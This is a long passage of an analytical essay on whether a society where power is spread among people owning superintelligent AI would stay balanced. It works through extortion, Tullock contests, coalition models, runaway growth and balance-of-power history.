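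Buterin objects that anyone who believes they are on the good side can adopt the same plan. He relies on the principle in Alexander's own earlier essays that logical argument works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone. If several laboratories followed Plan C, each could come to see the others' decisions as dangerous, and an arms race would follow. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also reports his warning that a narrow coalition of company leaders, policymakers and national authorities might end up governing advanced AI.

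If five laboratories are each 90 per cent sure that they are the most trustworthy, at least four of them are wrong. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing from their confidence about which one to trust.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) includes Alexander's reply. He accepts that the careful companies may fail to agree on a pause, but he does not think the better side should then surrender. He says war is evil, but he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace prefers a comparison in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

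Pace's comparison fits better because, unlike Ukraine's defence, a race to superintelligence might endanger the whole world. Alexander is right that if somebody is bound to win, it matters who. But Plan C also adds competitors to the race, and each new one gives the others a reason to hurry. Among the thousand, a person who secretly prepared to disarm everybody for the common good would look exactly like Ben with his secret project, so the neighbours would have good reason to strike.

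### Tyranny or catastrophe

Even a sincere founder would be asking everyone else to take one large risk to escape a smaller one that returns every year. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss this choice for AIs that pursue their own goals. If one in ten such AIs shares humanity's values, a world with a single winner has a one-in-ten chance of being safe. In a world with many AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side and could form alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AIs, but they concede that a single winner might be safer if conflict were persistent enough.

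The same comparison applies to human rulers. If *h* is the yearly chance of catastrophe without an authority, the chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Let *q* be the chance that an authority turns into a lasting tyranny. Assume for now that an authority would eliminate the risk of catastrophe and that tyranny would be just as bad as catastrophe. The authority is then the greater danger if *q* is higher than the chance of catastrophe without one over *T* years. The table shows how high *h* must be for an authority to be the safer choice.

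| Chance of tyranny | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% a year | 0.21% a year | 0.11% a year |
| 30% | 3.5% a year | 0.71% a year | 0.36% a year |
| 50% | 6.7% a year | 1.4% a year | 0.69% a year |

The illustrative yearly chance of one in 10 billion per person gave a yearly risk of 55 per cent among 8 billion people. Over one year, an authority would be safer than that even if it had a 50 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. Among a thousand people, the same chance per person gives a risk of about 0.001 per cent over a century, so an authority with almost any chance of becoming a tyranny would be more dangerous. The thousand would need an authority only if their fear of each other made war much more likely than that.

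The case for a single authority depends heavily on how bad tyranny is compared with catastrophe. If people would recover from the catastrophe in a few generations but never from the tyranny, one might count tyranny as three times as bad. With a 30 per cent chance of tyranny, the yearly risk of catastrophe needed to justify an authority over a century would then rise from 0.36 to 2.3 per cent. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody recovers from it, and the case for the authority becomes stronger again.

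An authority that starts well can also go bad later. If the chance of that is 1 per cent a year, it has a 63 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny within a century, however carefully people chose its first leaders. A way to remove bad leaders would therefore do more to make it safe than choosing the first ones more carefully.

A tyranny might be permanent, which is also a reason to wait before creating the authority. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.7 per cent, and another year's work on the authority's design would cut the chance of tyranny from 30 to 29 per cent, waiting is worth the risk. This holds only if the authority can still be created a year later, and the American nuclear monopoly Russell had in mind lasted just four years.

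## The forms conflict could take

Russell wanted a world government because he feared atomic war, but people as capable as the thousand could also hurt each other without weapons. They might blackmail a neighbour, win over the neighbour's friends or be first to claim a distant star. Each form of conflict poses a problem for at least one view of how such a society could stay at peace.

| Form | What the actor gains | Does the total shrink? | Who else suffers | View it troubles most |
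|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack | A neighbour's goods, or safety from that neighbour | Yes | Bystanders, especially those without machines | Abundance: frightened people may attack even when rich |
| Hidden build-up | A lead that others discover too late | Not until somebody uses it | Everyone, if the lead is decisive | Widely spread power: neighbours can't answer what they don't see |
| Sabotage | A better position relative to the victim | Yes | People who relied on what broke | Widely spread power: nobody may know whom to punish |
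| Extortion | Whatever the victim pays | Yes, if the threat goes ahead | Anyone the victim cares about | Abundance: richer people have more to lose |
| Persuasion | Other people's support | Not necessarily | People who stay outside the new majority | Single authority: winning over its officials wins its weapons |
| Race for unowned resources | The first claim | Yes, through haste | Later generations | Abundance: a larger prize attracts more spending |
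| Contest over law or rank | Control of the rules, or status | Yes, through spending | Everyone who has to live under the rules | Single authority: it becomes the largest prize |

This list is easier to reconcile with the view that equal power ends in catastrophe, although the last three forms of conflict could continue indefinitely without anyone dying.

### Attack, hidden build-up and sabotage

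An open attack is usually the easiest form of conflict to punish, because the survivors know who did it. It can also do enormous harm to outsiders. If two of the thousand fought with plagues, the billions of people without a superintelligence would have the least protection.

A hidden build-up like Ben's secret project harms nobody until he uses his lead, but even a false suspicion of one could provoke a first strike.

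A saboteur destroys things without taking them, so he gains only relative to others. Suppose Anna and Ben own 100 units each, and Ben can destroy 10 of Anna's units by spending one of his own. If they are the only two people, his share of the total rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent. In a society of a thousand people with 100 units each, the same attack slightly lowers his share, because the damage helps the other 998 as much as it helps him and only he has paid for it. To raise his share by spending one unit, he would have to destroy more than 999 units, or 1 per cent of what everyone else owns. People in a large society therefore have little reason to sabotage a single rival, unless they have a grudge. They have more reason to look for a way to damage nearly everybody at once, such as exploiting a flaw in software that most people use.

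### Extortion

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, two people, here called Anna and Ben, own $10,000 each. Anna has a button that would destroy all of Ben's money, but pressing it costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless Ben sends her $1,000.

If Ben cares only about his money and this one demand, he should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that Anna would press the button if he refused. Anna can profit even if he usually refuses. Suppose she always presses it after a refusal. She gains $1,000 when he pays and loses $500 when he doesn't, so the threat is worth making if he gives in more than a third of the time. If he gives in 40 per cent of the time, on average she gains $100 and he loses $6,400.

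A payment only moves $1,000 from Ben to Anna, while carrying out the threat destroys $10,500. Threats can also involve worse harms than lost money. An extortionist might threaten to torture strangers to put pressure on someone who can't bear cruelty. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats such threats as a source of "s-risk", the risk of suffering on a vast scale.

Once Ben has refused, Anna would save $500 by not pressing the button. If he knows this, he has no reason to pay. So she has a reason to commit herself in advance to pressing it, or to carry out part of the threat to show she is serious. She may also want a reputation for ruthlessness, as members of the mafia sometimes do. These tactics make Ben more likely to pay, but they also make the disaster more likely if he refuses.

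The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, studies what happens when such commitments are incompatible. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. If both do so before either can check what the other has done, the demands add up to 120 per cent and neither successor can back down. Two of the thousand could get into the same position by giving their machines irrevocable orders.

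A known policy of refusing is most useful before anyone has made a threat. If Anna is sure that Ben would refuse, she can only lose by threatening him. If he pays, the other 998 learn that threats against him work. Suppose there is an even chance that Anna would press the button if Ben refused, so that refusing would cost him $5,000 on average. Paying $1,000 once would cost him less, but if paying brought five more demands of the same size, it would cost him $6,000, and he should refuse.

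A policy of never giving in to threats deters only people who believe it, and everyone has a reason to claim to have one. Being able to read each other's plans might not help. Anna might back down because she sees that Ben will refuse, or Ben might give in because he sees that Anna has committed to carrying out her threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious answer to which would happen. If only Ben can read the other's plans, he may even be at a disadvantage, because Anna can commit herself knowing that he will see it, and he can't do the same to her. Refusing also doesn't deter someone who would enjoy carrying out the threat.

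Ben can make threats more expensive by preparing to retaliate. Suppose he has a button of his own that destroys $2,000 of Anna's money and costs him $1,000, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost her $2,500, so the threat is worth making only if he gives in more than 71 per cent of the time. But if she carries it out, together they lose $13,500 instead of $10,500. The neighbours may also find it hard to tell whether Ben built his button for retaliation or for extortion.

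The neighbours could agree to punish extortionists together. Extortion makes people worse off on average, so anyone who doesn't know whether they will make threats or receive them has a reason to support such an agreement. But each would still prefer to leave the effort and danger to others. They would probably also be quicker to defend something they all love than something only Ben cares about, so people with unusual values would be more exposed.

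Several extortionists might threaten the same person at once, each trying to outdo the rest. The victim couldn't satisfy them all, so some might carry out their threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that such "threat auctions" wouldn't work well, because so many demands would make refusing more attractive. Another possible protection is a surrogate goal, which draws threats towards something the victim doesn't mind losing. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

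### Winning people over

People can also gain power by changing what others want or whom they trust. If a creed starts with one believer, and every believer converts one new person a year, 512 of the thousand will believe it after nine years. Nobody has lost any machines or money, and the converts may be happy, but the other 488 now face a majority that could overpower them.

Like Christiano, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested in a 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", that some values may spread more easily by persuasion than others. The values that spread most easily would then win, whether or not they were the wisest. A personal superintelligence could warn its owner about manipulation, but somebody else's would be looking for whatever convinces the owner.

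Persuasion could be especially dangerous to a single authority. Someone who wants to control a world government may need to win over only the few officials who command its weapons, while controlling the thousand requires winning over several hundred people who each have their own machine.

### How peaceful rivals can use up a prize

Rivals can waste nearly the full value of what they compete for without ever attacking each other. The economist Gordon Tullock showed this with a simple model of a contest, which Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies to wars, lawsuits, lobbying and titles of nobility.

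*N* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. Each decides how much money to spend, nobody gets the money back, and each rival's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. If a rival spends *x* and the others together spend *S*, that rival's expected net gain is *xV*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*.

Another dollar is worth spending as long as it adds more than a dollar to expected winnings, which is true while *SV*/(*x* + *S*)² is greater than 1. If all *N* rivals spend the same amount, *S* is (*N* − 1)*x* and each spends *V*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Together they spend *V*(*N* − 1)/*N*, which is half the prize's value with two rivals, 90 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred.

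For a prize of $1 million, the results are:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Average gain per rival | Average gain if they draw lots instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $990,000 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $999 | $999,000 | $1 | $1,000 |

None of the rivals has miscalculated, because a rival who spent less would only lower their own chance of winning. Corchón notes that equal rivals would all be better off if somebody banned the contest. Unequal rivals might not agree to a ban. If one of two rivals values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as the other, that rival does better by competing than by taking an even chance of the prize without spending anything.

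The result depends on how much difference spending makes. If spending has half as much influence on the odds, the total spent is also halved. Some spending isn't wasted, since a race for a patent can produce useful inventions. But if a thousand people use their machines' time and energy to win a title, they get nothing except the title.

Real people may do worse than the model. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Sekeris, 2025) shows that rivals who overestimate the effect of their own efforts can together spend more than the prize is worth. When there are many rivals and each is only a little overconfident, more overconfidence makes them spend more. It also brings more people into the contest. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (Baye, Kovenock and De Vries) covers contests in which the highest spender always wins. In these, even fully rational rivals together spend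 more than the prize is worth in 44 to 50 per cent of cases, though not on average.

Abundance has two opposite effects on the number of rivals. In Corchón's model, people keep joining the contest until they would do equally well by producing something instead. If each could earn $10,000 that way, ten people would compete for the million dollars. If each could earn $40,000, only five would. Growth reduces the number of rivals when it raises what people can earn by producing, but increases it when it makes the prize more valuable. If the prize also became four times as valuable in this example, the number would return to ten.

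### Contests over law and rank

If the thousand created a final authority, control over its laws might be worth more than anything they owned, because those laws would bind everyone. Tullock's model implies that they would spend in proportion to that value to gain control. Even if the authority stopped them from shooting each other, they could still spend most of their wealth trying to influence it.

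Larger groups have a smaller advantage in such contests than their numbers suggest. Suppose six hundred people want one law and four hundred want another. Each person decides how much effort to contribute, and doubling that effort is four times as burdensome. Members of the larger group each contribute about 18 per cent less than members of the smaller one, because they can rely on each other, and their side wins about 55 per cent of the time. If the winners have to divide a fixed prize among themselves, both sides make the same total effort and have an even chance of winning.

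Conflict over rank is worse than conflict over laws in one respect, because a good law may benefit even people who opposed it. If all thousand people build taller towers and end up in the same order, they have used a great deal of steel without changing anyone's rank.

### Races for what nobody owns

Unowned resources go to whoever reaches them first, so rivals may use much of what they find just to get ahead. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models this for settlers who spread from star to star. In the model, nobody enforces property rights over empty stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", ships that try to found new colonies. Most of these ships are lost on the way.

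Suppose a colony can expect ten of its seeds to survive. Other settlers could leave earlier with fewer seeds and still have a few survivors, which would put them ahead. Whoever gives up spare growth for speed takes the lead, until no one has any left. At the front, each colony has on average only one seed that survives to found another, so all of the colonies' growth goes into keeping up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

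The model applies only if there are many generations of settlers with varied aims and the freedom to act on them. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, which allows selection to work over many generations. Ships that crossed much longer distances would need only a few generations, so the most reckless settlers would have less time to take over. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) also makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If the thousand divided up the stars before leaving, and each could protect their share, they would have much less reason to hurry.

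### Losing what people value without a fight

Competition can also change the competitors. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom imagines people handing more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that do it better, until no conscious person is left. In another scenario, conscious beings survive but give up humour, love, games and art because these don't help anyone multiply. He concludes that only a singleton could reliably prevent such outcomes.

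Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, calls such situations "multipolar traps". Suppose a thousand traders each spend ten hours a week with their children. One of them works those hours instead and takes customers from the others, who then have to work the extra hours too. In the end they all have as many customers as before but no time with their children.

Alexander names spare resources, physical limits and coordination among the things that hold these traps back, and expects technology to weaken all of them. The need for sleep is a physical limit on how much people can sacrifice to their work, but someone who could replace their sleeping mind with a machine would no longer have that limit. The effect on spare resources is less clear in the example, since the thousand would be rich enough to lose some customers and still live very well.

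*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic, partly because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. It argues that assuming they are 95 per cent selfish already makes a large difference. Whether it does depends on the type of conflict. People who count a dollar lost by somebody else as five cents of their own would refuse to gain $40 if it cost each of 999 neighbours a dollar, because they would count the damage as about $50. But in Tullock's contest with a thousand rivals, the same concern for others only lowers the total spent from 99.9 to 94.9 per cent of the prize, because a rival who holds back saves the others no money and only gives them a better chance of winning.

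A stronger reply is that people who foresee the loss can agree to avoid it. Carlsmith is optimistic about this when every party would prefer the agreement, and thinks better technology may make agreements easier to reach. The thousand rivals for $1 million would each be about $999 better off on average if they drew lots. But they would need a way to prevent cheating, because anyone could win the whole prize by spending a dollar if everyone else spent nothing.

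No agreement will restrain people who like wasting resources, because the others have nothing to offer them in return. Carlsmith calls these people "locusts". They want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. People with other aims can often copy a ruthless rival's methods and enjoy the proceeds later. But only a locust would burn an entire galaxy to make a ship 1 per cent faster, since everyone else wants the galaxy for something.

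One commenter on the talk thinks defence has about an 80 per cent chance of being easier than attack in space. If it is, other people could keep what they had already claimed, even if they lost some races. The commenter therefore expects unrestrained locusts to destroy only about 20 per cent of the value of the future.

If defence is not that strong, people might have to forbid anyone to create locusts, or limit everyone's growth and weapons. Carlsmith believes the best futures would need much of this control, but finds it frightening because it could lead to tyranny or stagnation. He also warns against assuming that a world of locusts would be worthless. Locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with that kind of intelligence. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and doubts that kindness to the weak would survive.

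## Whether equal power stays equal

If locusts appeared among the thousand, the others could stop them only while power was widely spread. Power could become concentrated if a majority threw out a minority and took their property, or if some people grew faster than the rest.

### When a majority can expel the rest

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; revised 2008) models a society of people with guns who can't make binding promises. Any group that owns more than half of the guns can permanently expel everyone else and divide the society's wealth among its members in proportion to the guns each one has. Members who own more than half of the group's guns can then do the same to the rest of the group.

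Suppose everyone has nearly the same number of guns, but never exactly the same number. If two people live together, the one with slightly more guns throws out the other. Three people can live together because, although any two could throw out the third, the weaker of those two would then be alone with someone stronger and would lose everything. So the weaker one refuses to join in, and all three stay.

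A group of four is unstable because three of them can expel the fourth and know they will be safe together afterwards. Groups of five and six also shrink to three. In a group of seven, attackers would need at least four people for a majority. But a group of four, five or six would later shrink to three, so the people who would be expelled next refuse to help, and all seven stay.

By the same reasoning, each safe size is twice the previous one plus one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. A group of any other size shrinks to the largest safe size below its own. Members get a larger share when their partners are weaker, so they choose the weakest partners with whom they can still win. A group of a thousand near-equals would shrink to 511 by removing its strongest 489 members.

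| People at the start | People who remain | People expelled | Safe gap between strongest and weakest who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | just under 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | just under 100% |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 511 | 489 | 0.39% |
| 8.2 billion | 4,294,967,295 | about 3.9 billion | 1 part in 2.1 billion |

The last column shows how nearly equal people's power has to be for the pattern to hold. In a group of seven, the three strongest must be weaker than the other four combined, which is certain if nobody has as much as a third more power than anybody else. In a group of 511, the strongest 255 must be weaker than the other 256 combined, so even differences of half a per cent could break the pattern.

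Losing a single member can also make a safe group unsafe. Rome's First Triumvirate was an informal alliance of Caesar, Pompey and Crassus. Crassus died in 53 BCE, and four years later the other two were at war. One case proves little, and the war had other causes, but the outcome fits what the model implies when a group of three becomes a group of two.

### Why billions of people would not behave like this

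The result for 8.2 billion people is absurd. In the model, just over half of humanity expels the rest, but if the population were about 390 million larger, it would be a safe size and nobody would be expelled. Some of the assumptions that produce this result are much more reasonable for a thousand people than for billions.

One assumption is that people can find the right partners. More than four billion people would have to agree on a list of names and know everyone's power to within one part in two billion. The list would also split families. If it ignored family ties, a family of four would have less than an 8 per cent chance of all being on it. A thousand people with superintelligences could draw up such a list fairly easily, though they would still need accurate figures for each other's power.

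The model also leaves out the damage and danger involved in expelling people. When 511 people expel 489, each of the winners gets about 1.96 times what they had before. If the fighting destroyed more than 49 per cent of everything, they would end up poorer. A much smaller risk of death would deter them if extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot. If value grows with the logarithm of wealth, as in Drexler's argument, a person who owns 1,000 units should refuse to join when the chance of losing everything is above 9 per cent.

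Finally, the model assumes that the losers do not fight back. If each of the 489 could kill one of the 511 before being eliminated, only 22 people would be left. Like Zuckerberg's plan for stronger defenders, the model works only if people's power adds up when they join together. It therefore fits a society with good defences against lone attackers better than one that relies on deterrence. Such defences make individuals safer from each other but may leave them exposed to majorities.

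Requiring a larger majority to expel people does not always help. Suppose a group needs 60 per cent of the power to expel others. Two near-equals can now live together, because neither has 60 per cent. But three near-equals are unsafe, because any two of them can expel the third without fearing each other afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a stricter rule can shrink the ruling group by making smaller groups safe.

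### Why strength can be a disadvantage

The strongest person does not necessarily win in this model. In one example from Acemoglu and colleagues, four people have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The person with 10 is stronger than any two of the others combined, so nobody wants to be in a group of three with that person. The three weaker people are safe together, and their combined power is 12, so they expel the strongest. If the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10 instead, the weakest person is expelled, because the other three are the only safe group of three.

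A person can therefore gain by giving up weapons. If the person with 10 units destroyed 5.5 of them, the people with 3 and 4 would prefer this newly harmless partner to the person with 5. The person who disarmed would then get 39 per cent of the wealth instead of nothing. The person with 5 also has a reason to disarm, and the scheme works only if everyone can see that the weapons are gone.

A three-way duel gives a similar result. Suppose three people fire at the same moment, round after round, until at most one is alive. The best shot hits 90 per cent of the time, the second-best 70 per cent and the worst 30 per cent. Each does best by aiming at the stronger of the other two, so two people aim at the best shot and nobody aims at the worst. The worst shot is the last one alive 74 per cent of the time, the best shot 13 per cent and the second-best 5 per cent, and all three die in the other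 8 per cent of cases.

Anna might therefore be in more danger the further she pulls ahead of her neighbours. That works against the concentration of power, as long as others can see her lead and still act on it. But it is a dangerous way to keep people equal and gives Anna a strong reason to hide her progress. The duel's rules also force people to shoot. If all three preferred living together to being the sole survivor, and could trust each other, they could put their guns down.

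### When balancing protects every member

In the 1980s, the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook reached a more hopeful result about states. In their model, a state that has more than half of all resources can take everything, as in the gun model. But here the winners absorb the losers' resources, and states can hand over resources to save themselves.

Suppose three states own 120, 100 and 80 units, and the two larger ones plan to divide up the smallest. The smallest can give 30 of its units to the largest, which then owns 150, half of the total. The other two also own 150 together, so they can't defeat it. But they won't help it gain any more, because with even one more unit it could defeat them both. No state can make another move, so all three survive, though the smallest has only 50 units left.

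The general condition is that each member must be able to turn some losing group into a winning one by joining it. Suppose two states have 10 units each and a third has 1. The small state is safe because it decides which of the large ones has a majority. If a fourth state with 10 units is added, any two of the large states have a majority without the small one, so the large states can divide up the small one and lose nothing.

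Near-equals would nearly always pass this test, so all thousand people can be safe in Niou and Ordeshook's model, while 489 are expelled in the gun model. The results differ mainly because the losers' power disappears in the gun model, which leaves the winners as evenly matched as before. In Niou and Ordeshook's model somebody takes that power over, so people are more careful about helping an attacker who might then be strong enough to attack them. The thousand own machines that a conqueror could probably use, so their situation may be closer to Niou and Ordeshook's model.

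But the test protects only people with enough power to matter. Anyone who fell far behind could become like the small state with three large neighbours, and the billions of people with no superintelligence would start in that position.

### Growing at different speeds

Equality can end without anyone attacking anyone else. If two fortunes start equal and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 2 per cent, the first is 2.7 times as large after a century and about 17,000 times as large after a thousand years. Someone whose fortune grew at 3 per cent while the other 999 people's grew at 2 per cent would own more than all of them together after about 708 years. Anna needed only seventeen years because her advantage was much larger.

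Luck alone can produce large differences between people with the same abilities. Suppose a thousand people start with equal fortunes, and each year every fortune has an equal chance of growing by a fifth or shrinking by a tenth, independently of the others. After a century, the richest ten people would own nearly a fifth of everything.

Copying does help when the leader's advantage is a better method. Suppose the leader grows by 3 per cent a year and the others by 2 per cent, but copying closes a twentieth of the gap each year (measured in logarithms, so that each doubling counts the same). The leader's advantage then stops growing at about 22 per cent. Christiano's argument about copying relies on something like this.

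All this assumes that rich people's wealth grows no faster than poor people's when both use the same methods. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if it did. Today, to produce more, a country has to wait for its workers to have children or find better methods. Once AI and robots can do all the work, it can spend its output on more AI and robots, which produce more output to spend on still more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

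The simplest version makes the growth rate proportional to size. An economy that starts with *Y*₀ units then has *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*) units after *t* years, where *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. This formula reaches infinity in a finite time, which no real economy can do, so at some point growth has to stop speeding up.

How much a small lead matters depends mostly on how fast growth is when it stops speeding up. Suppose *k* is 0.001 and two countries start with 51 and 49 units, so they initially grow at 5.1 and 4.9 per cent a year. Both go through the same stages, but the larger one reaches each about ten months earlier. If growth speeds up until output doubles every five years and then stays at that rate, the ten months make little difference. If output comes to double every six weeks, the smaller country falls far behind before it reaches the same rate.

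| Fastest doubling time | Leader's final share, starting from 51% | Leader's final share, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 53% | 93% |
| 2 years | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1 year | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 3 months | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 6 weeks | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

Davidson thinks that machines and AI could both double in weeks at the limits of technology. A country that starts far ahead doesn't need growth that fast, because with 70 units against 30 it is nineteen years ahead.

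### Trade, copying and the next split

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country today earns more than a quarter of world income and no company as much as 1 per cent. Even a quarter would not be enough to pull ahead of the rest of the world, because countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. If the United States tried to grow on its own with 25 per cent of world output, the other countries could form a bloc with 75 per cent and outgrow it.

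The leader therefore needs more than half of the total before it can safely shut the others out. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar change would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already have more than half. No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips in particular depend on firms in several countries, so cutting off trade would be expensive at first. But when output doubles every few weeks, a country might accept a temporary loss in exchange for permanent dominance.

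Copying is a much more serious obstacle. China and Japan grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century largely by adopting methods invented elsewhere. A leader would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad, since a buyer can take a robot apart to learn how to make one. American AI would also be most useful when combined with foreign workers and factories, so the new machines might well end up in a country like Germany. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and is unsure whether any country would attempt this.

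A critic replied that copying might slow sharply once AIs do all the research, because there would be no human researchers to bribe or hire. If that is right, one of the main forces that have kept countries fairly equal could disappear just when small leads begin to matter most. A thousand people who each have an obedient AI would be in that position from the start. None of them would have staff who could leave for a rival, and Ben could keep a better method secret as long as his AI could stop others from finding it.

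Davidson also considers a version with a hundred equal people. Fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee the later rounds might prefer not to start the first.

The gun model answers the same problem more exactly. A group of 51 near-equals would later shrink to 31, so twenty of its members should refuse to help form it. A group of 63 would be safe. Foresight therefore saves twelve more people than Davidson's first step would, but the other 37 still lose everything.

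Davidson gives several reasons why fear of the next split might not hold people back. They might be willing to take the risk, or they might have a way to promise convincingly that there would not be another split. The two reasons Davidson finds most persuasive are that a shared ideology could hold the larger group together, and that a single country has a government to stop half its economy from breaking away. The thousand have no government, but a shared ideology could work for them, and it would make a majority's attack on the rest more likely to succeed.

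Even a single company might outgrow everyone else, though Forethought considers it unlikely. Suppose a company has the only advanced AI and a trillion dollars' worth of factories and robots. If these double every month, they will be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital that the rest of the world owns. If they double once a year, the rate Davidson originally expected soon after AI reaches human level, they will be worth less than $2 trillion after nine months. Davidson later thought faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might greatly improve itself first.

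A temporary lead can also become permanent if the leader uses it to claim unowned resources. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a leader could take most of the rest before the others arrive. If growth eventually reaches a limit set by physics, the others will catch up in knowledge, but the leader will still own what it took. This is a more worrying result of the race for unowned resources than the waste, because a leader with 90 per cent of output might get 90 per cent of the solar system without cheating anybody.

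### How likely is it that a few people end up in control?

The most recent estimate, from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026), is a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them want.

Most of this risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes involving only company leaders add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because a company's own government could see what was happening and has the means to stop it.

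These numbers have wide ranges. They combine intuition with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions, so 23 per cent is better read as one informed person's opinion than as a measurement. The other 77 per cent includes worlds without a balance of power, such as one run by two hundred people or by a democratic world government.

The estimate starts from today's world, where power is already very unequal, so it is partly an estimate of whether a society of equals would ever exist. The reason given for the low risk from companies also does not apply to the thousand, because they have no government that could stop someone who was getting too powerful.

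### What happened to systems of states

States have lived with no ruler above them for thousands of years, so their history should give some idea of whether a balance of power lasts. Until the 2000s, most research on this was about modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) covers eight cases from elsewhere or from earlier times, which together span more than two thousand years. The full studies are in a companion book, *Balance of Power in World History* (2007).

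"Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History" found no general tendency towards balance. Assyria came to dominate the ancient Middle East, Rome the Mediterranean, the Maurya dynasty most of India and the state of Qin all of China. In East Asia, China was far stronger than its neighbours for most of the period between 1300 and 1900. The Greek cities did fight off Persia in the fifth century BCE, but they lost their independence to Macedon in the next century and later to Rome.

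Eight cases are too few to give a reliable probability, and the researchers did not pick them at random. The result also depends on where one draws the boundaries of a system, since Rome ruled the Mediterranean but never conquered Persia. Still, if states reliably united against a rising power, there should be far fewer examples like these. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and similarly concluded that the strong forms of the theory do not fit the evidence. A weak form may fit, but only without the prediction that the pressure to balance produces a balance.

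The Chinese case, which Victoria Hui studies in *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007), is the most discouraging for anyone who expects a balance of power to last. China had more than a hundred small states in the eighth century BCE, but only seven large ones were left by the Warring States period, which began in the fifth century. One of these was Qin. The other six understood the danger of domination, and their diplomats argued openly about whether to unite against Qin or make terms with it. Several alliances formed and broke up. Qin offered separate deals to some of its rivals while it attacked others, and it conquered all six between 230 and 221 BCE.

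The gun model, in which seven near-equals should be safe, doesn't fit this case because Qin was stronger than most of the other states and could take over what it conquered. Suppose Qin had 25 units of power and each of the six others had 12.5. Any three of them together could have beaten it. After conquering one state, Qin would have had 37.5 units, and stopping it would have taken four of the remaining five. After conquering two, it would have been as strong as all the rest combined. The others had to act early, when each still saw the danger as somebody else's problem and hoped its neighbours would do the fighting.

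Qin could absorb its conquests because it was unusually well organised. Its reformers had replaced hereditary lords with appointed officials, and it could tax and conscript people directly. Many other conquerors were much better at winning battles than at governing afterwards. A conqueror among the thousand would not have this problem if the captured machines obeyed their new owner as well as the old one. The difficulty of running an empire has probably protected many weak states, and obedient AI could remove that difficulty.

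Dominant empires also fell, including the Assyrian and the Maurya. The Qin dynasty collapsed fifteen years after it united China, which later broke up and reunited several times. So the record does not show that states always settle into either one permanent empire or a permanent balance. Bostrom's point about surveillance is the main reason to think that a future empire might last longer.

Europe is the best evidence that power can become concentrated in far fewer hands without ending up in one. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about five hundred more or less independent political units there in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. Wars destroyed many of the others, and some merged through marriage or joined larger nations such as Germany and Italy. Yet the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all failed to dominate the continent for long.

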